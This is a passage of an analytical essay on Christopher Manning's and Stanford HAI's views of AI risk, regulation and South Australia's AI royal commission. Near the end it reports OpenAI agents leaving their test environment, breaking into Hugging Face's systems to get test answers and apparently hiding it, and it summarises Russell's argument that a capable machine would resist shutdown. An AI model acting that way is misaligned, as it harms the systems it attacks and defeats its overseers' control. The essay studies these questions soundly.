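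It is harder to tell which rules he would support. The harms he listed in 2023 come from people using AI, and according to the Singapore notes he also looked downstream for ways to control harm. Both suggest he would favor laws on uses such as political persuasion or automated hiring, with fewer restrictions on building models. Such laws would do little about a system that acted against its developers' wishes, because it could cause harm before any customer used it. They make most sense if that danger is remote, as Manning thinks it is.

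In these interviews and lectures, Manning did not take a position on three recent proposals that would help show which limits on AI he supports. The notes from Singapore do not mention them either. A March 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. California's bill SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The European Union's AI Act places duties on both the developers and the users of AI. Manning's general support for regulation is not enough to infer his views on these proposals.

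### South Australia's royal commission

On October 1, 2026, South Australia appointed Manning to its Royal Commission into Artificial Intelligence, a formal public inquiry that advises the state government. *Royal Commission into Artificial Intelligence announced* (2026), from the Department of the Premier and Cabinet, lists the other members as Iain Ross, the chair, and Kate Pounder. Ross is an economist and former Federal Court judge who led Australia's national workplace tribunal for more than a decade. Pounder used to run the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body.

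The state's premier, Peter Malinauskas, had announced the inquiry in August after meeting OpenAI, Anthropic and Apple in the United States. He told SBS News, in *Australia is getting its first major inquiry into AI* (2026), that the alternative was to let the industry develop "unregulated and unchecked". The opposition objected to the expense. In InDaily's *SA govt spearheads AI Royal Commission as cost questioned* (2026), the state's Liberal leader said the inquiry looked like a "headline on the taxpayers dime". The government expects to spend up to A$3 million.

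The terms of reference are close to Manning's second class of risk. According to The Queenslander's *Former judge selected as nation-first AI probe boots up* (2026), the commissioners must examine how AI will affect productivity, jobs and education, and how to reduce the harm to employment. They must also consider its effects on trust and democracy and the importance of keeping innovation "human-centric", and identify laws and policies that would encourage safe development and use. The published accounts of the terms do not mention extinction or loss of control, which probably reflects a state government's limited power over the companies building the most advanced models more than the commissioners' beliefs.

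*South Australia names AI Royal Commission panel* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the inquiry will not cover infrastructure such as data centers, and that the government will not delay other AI rules or policies while it waits for the findings. The South Australian government's *Royal Commission into Artificial Intelligence* page sets a deadline of July 1, 2027 for the final report.

Manning's business interests could matter here. Information Age described him as a general partner at AIX Ventures and a "distinguished member of the technical staff" at Moonlake AI, a startup that AIX has funded. The commission will recommend how a state should adopt and regulate AI, and companies in AIX's portfolio could gain from faster adoption or lighter rules. Others also have industry ties. Pounder has worked with OpenAI, and the state has signed an agreement with the company to develop skills and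 attract investment.

These interests are a good reason for the commission to publish its members' holdings and explain how it handles conflicts, but they do not show that its advice will favor industry. Manning's stated fear that a few companies will take most of the money is some evidence against that, and a panel without industry experience might struggle with the technical questions. Information Age listed his company posts without raising a conflict, while The Queenslander mentioned only his university work. Neither article quoted Manning.

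## Does a human-centered view of AI imply doubt about existential risk?

Manning's 2019 slides presented HAI's three principles and also told his audience to fear powerful people more than powerful machines. He does not appear to have published an argument connecting the two. A reader could build one from statements by Manning, Li and HAI, but only by also assuming that AI will stay under human control.

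### From the framing to the doubt

The strongest version goes like this:

1. AI is a tool with no aims of its own, so people can decide what becomes of it.
2. What matters about AI is its effect on people.
3. The effects people can already observe are on work, truth and fairness.
4. Researchers and governments should therefore concentrate on those effects and not on extinction.

Li has said most of this. In a 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, she called AI "just a powerful tool" and not a conscious being. The title of Afifi-Sabet (2026), *Tools don't have independent values — their values are human values*, comes from a remark of hers. HAI also holds that people can steer the technology, as in the headline of its November conference report, *AI’s Future Is Still a Choice*. Under HAI's mission statement, human impact should guide AI.

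Most of the harms Li lists are already under way. In an October 2026 podcast, which 虎嗅网 published in Chinese as *AI 教母李飞飞深度访谈* (2026), she talked about deepfakes, disrupted jobs, teachers being left behind by the technology, and productivity gains that most people might never share.

Manning called AI "partners and tools" in his definition, and his own worries are much the same. He came close to the conclusion in 2023, when he complained that the obsession with superintelligent AI drew energy away from existing problems. But he did not derive this from HAI's principles, and it does not appear in HAI's definitions or mission statement. It was Li who claimed that AI has no aims of its own, and the argument as a whole is a reconstruction.

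Even if every step holds, the conclusion is about where to direct attention, not how likely extinction is. Someone could think the danger considerable and still accept the conclusion, perhaps because they saw no useful way to reduce the danger. Manning's stronger view, that there is no reason to expect a takeover, depends almost entirely on the claim that AI is a controllable tool.

### Goals, forecasts and control

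"AI should augment people" is a goal for developers, and a person can hold it while being hopeful or gloomy about what they will build. Li distinguishes this goal from a prediction. In another interview from October 2026, published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (2026), she said that people should think of AI as enhancing humans and not replacing them, and added that this was at least what she hoped AI would be.

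The principle that AI should be judged by its effect on people does not support doubt about existential risk either. Extinction would be the largest effect AI could have on people, so anyone who holds this principle has a strong reason to worry about extinction if it is at all likely, and can set it aside only after arguing that it is not.

The fact that other harms are already visible is also a weak reason to discount existential risk. Visible harms are worth working on because they are easier to study and fix, but some harms are much easier to prevent than to repair. HAI has also considered future harms. Li and Etchemendy warned about automation and insecure jobs in 2018, years before economists had good data on how language models were affecting young workers.

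The remaining question is control. Li's point that AI is not conscious doesn't settle it, because the usual argument for existential risk applies even to a system without consciousness or values in any rich sense. The argument requires that the system be good at achieving some objective, that this objective differ from what its developers wanted, and that people be unable to correct the system in time.

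Etchemendy granted part of this in the Hoover interview. He recalled that an automated defense system on an American warship had contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian passenger plane over the Persian Gulf. He thought AI was no different in kind, and concluded that people must be vigilant about machines "doing what we intend them to do". By his own account, then, a tool can act against its users' intentions. The remaining dispute is whether people will always be able to notice and stop it.

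Li's more recent remarks have the same difficulty. On September 22, 2026, according to 东方财富网's *李飞飞加入“AI减速”论战* (2026), she compared AI with electricity and the steam engine, said that its systemic risks ultimately depend on how people develop, manage and use it, and insisted that people must control technology. That demand is reasonable, but the argument for existential risk is about systems that might plan around the people operating them, which a steam engine cannot do.

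Another question is whether people can act together, even if engineers know how to control each system. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes two stereotyped camps in the debate. The camp focused on present harms believes developers have a great deal of power over AI's effects. The camp focused on extinction thinks competition between companies and countries puts part of the outcome beyond any individual's control. Humanity as a whole may be able to shape AI even if no single competing company can.

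### Russell's route to the opposite conclusion

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is the clearest example of someone with a human-centered view of AI who regards advanced AI as a possible threat to human existence. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that a machine's only purpose should be to realize human preferences, a view at least as human-centered as anything HAI has written.

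He criticizes the usual way of building AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. People care about far more than they can write down, so the objective will leave things out. A machine told to reduce the acidity of the oceans might do so through a chemical reaction that uses up much of the oxygen in the atmosphere. A badly chosen objective is more dangerous in a more capable machine. A weak machine would never find that reaction, but a very capable one might. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since it could not finish the job otherwise.

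Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and have to learn it from human behavior. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues showed why this helps in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a robot can take an action but does not know its value to a person, *U*. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is *E*[*U*]. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits and lets the person decide, the person will allow the action only when *U* is positive, so the expected value is *E*[max(*U*, 0)], which is never worse than either alternative.

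For example, if the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10, acting at once has an expected value of 2, while waiting has an expected value of 6. The robot therefore does better by letting a person decide whether to switch it off. If it were certain that the action was good, it would gain nothing by waiting. The result also assumes that the person judges correctly, and a robot that expects people to make mistakes often has less reason to defer to them.

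Russell's argument does not establish that a catastrophe is likely. Developers do not train today's language models on a single, clearly specified goal, and a model can learn much about human preferences from text. The argument does show that someone can start from human preferences and still be alarmed about AI. Russell and HAI's leaders disagree about whether ordinary development methods will produce machines that people can correct, and defining human-centered AI does not resolve that disagreement.

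Russell has continued to give this warning. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that he told an audience in New Delhi that AI systems could overpower their makers, with human civilization as "collateral damage". He believed that the heads of the main AI companies each wanted to stop racing but could not stop alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

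Many people support Manning's complaint about wasted energy, and Li has made a similar one. *AI越来越强，人却越来越怕* (小小, 2026), an account of Li's August interview with Bloomberg, reports that she criticized Silicon Valley's extreme stories about human extinction and AGI ruling over people, which she thought were distracting from real policy work. She also thought it was dangerous for anyone to believe they knew better than everyone else what was best for humanity.

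*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, is the most careful defense of this view. Governments pass only so many laws a year, and researchers and funders also have limited time and money. People take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so one dramatic danger can crowd out others. Safety rules can also conflict. A law restricting the open release of models might make it harder for a dangerous system to spread, but it could also reduce transparency and protect monopolies. This example is relevant to Manning, who has argued for open science.

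They accept research on extinction but do not want it to become a global priority. They think extinction is very unlikely because AI depends on people for power, chips and repairs. Before AI could do without people, someone would have to automate mining, shipping and manufacturing, and each stage would give people a chance to intervene. This is a better argument than Manning's comparison with science fiction because it identifies what would have to change. But it relies on people noticing the warning signs and being willing to act on them while their competitors press ahead.

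The evidence so far is mostly against a simple version of the distraction claim. Hoes and Gilardi exposed people to stories about existential risk from AI. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, the participants became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. President Biden's executive order on AI is also some evidence against the claim. It came out in October 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, and still dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs.

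*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds weaknesses in critics' argument that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear of extinction, and more investment need not mean less attention to harm.

The best reply is that individual opinion is the wrong thing to measure, because people can worry about two things at once more easily than a legislature can pass two bills. The same review notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' time. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, most of the discussion of risks was about the most advanced systems, which is the kind of crowding out critics have in mind. Even if an executive order mentions every concern, very little of it may be enforced.

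So the claim may be true of some institutions, but it wouldn't support Manning's doubt, because a real danger can still take up too much of a committee's time. Bristow and colleagues trace the camps' disputes about resources partly to a more basic disagreement over how likely uncontrollable AI is.

The two sets of concerns also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. Manning's prediction of unemployment, inequality and unrest would fit that pattern, since a country in turmoil is less able to manage a dangerous technology. One of the AI experts questioned for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) said the top misconception about catastrophic risk is that it will come from rogue AI instead of "slow structural harms to society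 that accumulate".

### People at HAI disagree

If the human-centered view implied doubt about existential risk, HAI's leading figures should share that doubt, and Li and Etchemendy largely do. In the Hoover interview, Etchemendy said of AI, "It's not that it's going to suddenly take over the world," and Li agreed. They mainly offered reassurance by comparing AI with earlier technologies. Stanford HAI's *AI Pioneer Fei-Fei Li*, a summary of an earlier interview, describes her as "more concerned" about risks that are "here and now", which ranks the risks without denying any of them. R&D World reported that Li also told an audience to bring "science, not science fiction" back to the debate.

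Li has a financial stake in AI's progress. In September 2026, the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy World Labs, the company she co-founded, for about $8.2 billion in stock, and named her its next chief scientist. That stake is a reason to check her arguments carefully, though she was calling AI a tool well before the deal.

Other HAI faculty sounded much more worried the same month, at a panel on whether anyone could slow AI down. They discussed a case in which OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were trying to get the answers to a test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own testing.

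Rob Reich, the political scientist who has been an associate director since HAI opened, was troubled most by what looked like deliberate deception. He said that researchers also lack a mature science for explaining how advanced models behave, and that the combination gave "genuine cause for concern". *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, Stanford HAI's report of the panel, also includes other views. Diyi Yang, a computer scientist and HAI faculty affiliate, said that researchers already knew models would exploit shortcuts to meet an objective, but she was struck by the scale, with hundreds of agents working together over a long period. Surya Ganguli, one of HAI's first associate directors, thought that groups of models could develop properties that no single model has, and that the science of such groups was only beginning.

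These remarks count against the claim that AI is simply a tool, though none is a forecast of extinction. The agents pursued a result that nobody at OpenAI wanted and seem to have tried to avoid detection. Hugging Face, the company they attacked, did stop them, which gives some comfort to people who trust human control. It is less comforting that OpenAI, which was running the agents, took longer than Hugging Face to understand what had happened.

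In November, at an HAI-sponsored event, Reich interviewed Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over the risk of extinction. Grayson (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*, reported that about 200 people came. Coxon wanted governments to limit training to 5% of the computing power used for AI, to allow more time for safety research. Reich asked whether the world was on the brink of an "intelligence explosion", and teased Coxon for seeming to prefer a "benevolent technocrat" to political activism. HAI evidently considers the risk of extinction worth discussing, though sponsoring the event does not mean that it agrees with Coxon.

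The two sides differ less on what to do next. In September, Li called for independent bodies and universities to help set safety benchmarks, because companies should not be the only judges of their own systems. The proposals at the HAI panel also included independent testing. Someone who thinks a takeover very unlikely can support independent testing for fairness or reliability, while someone who fears one can support it as an early warning.

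On its current mission page, HAI offers "a rigorous, empirically grounded alternative to the extremes" in public debate. Manning similarly described a narrow path between careless building and paralyzing fear in his 2025 talk. He was an associate director of HAI at the time, so he may have brought the idea to the institute or picked it up there. The resemblance may also be a coincidence, since people in most arguments like to place themselves between two extremes.
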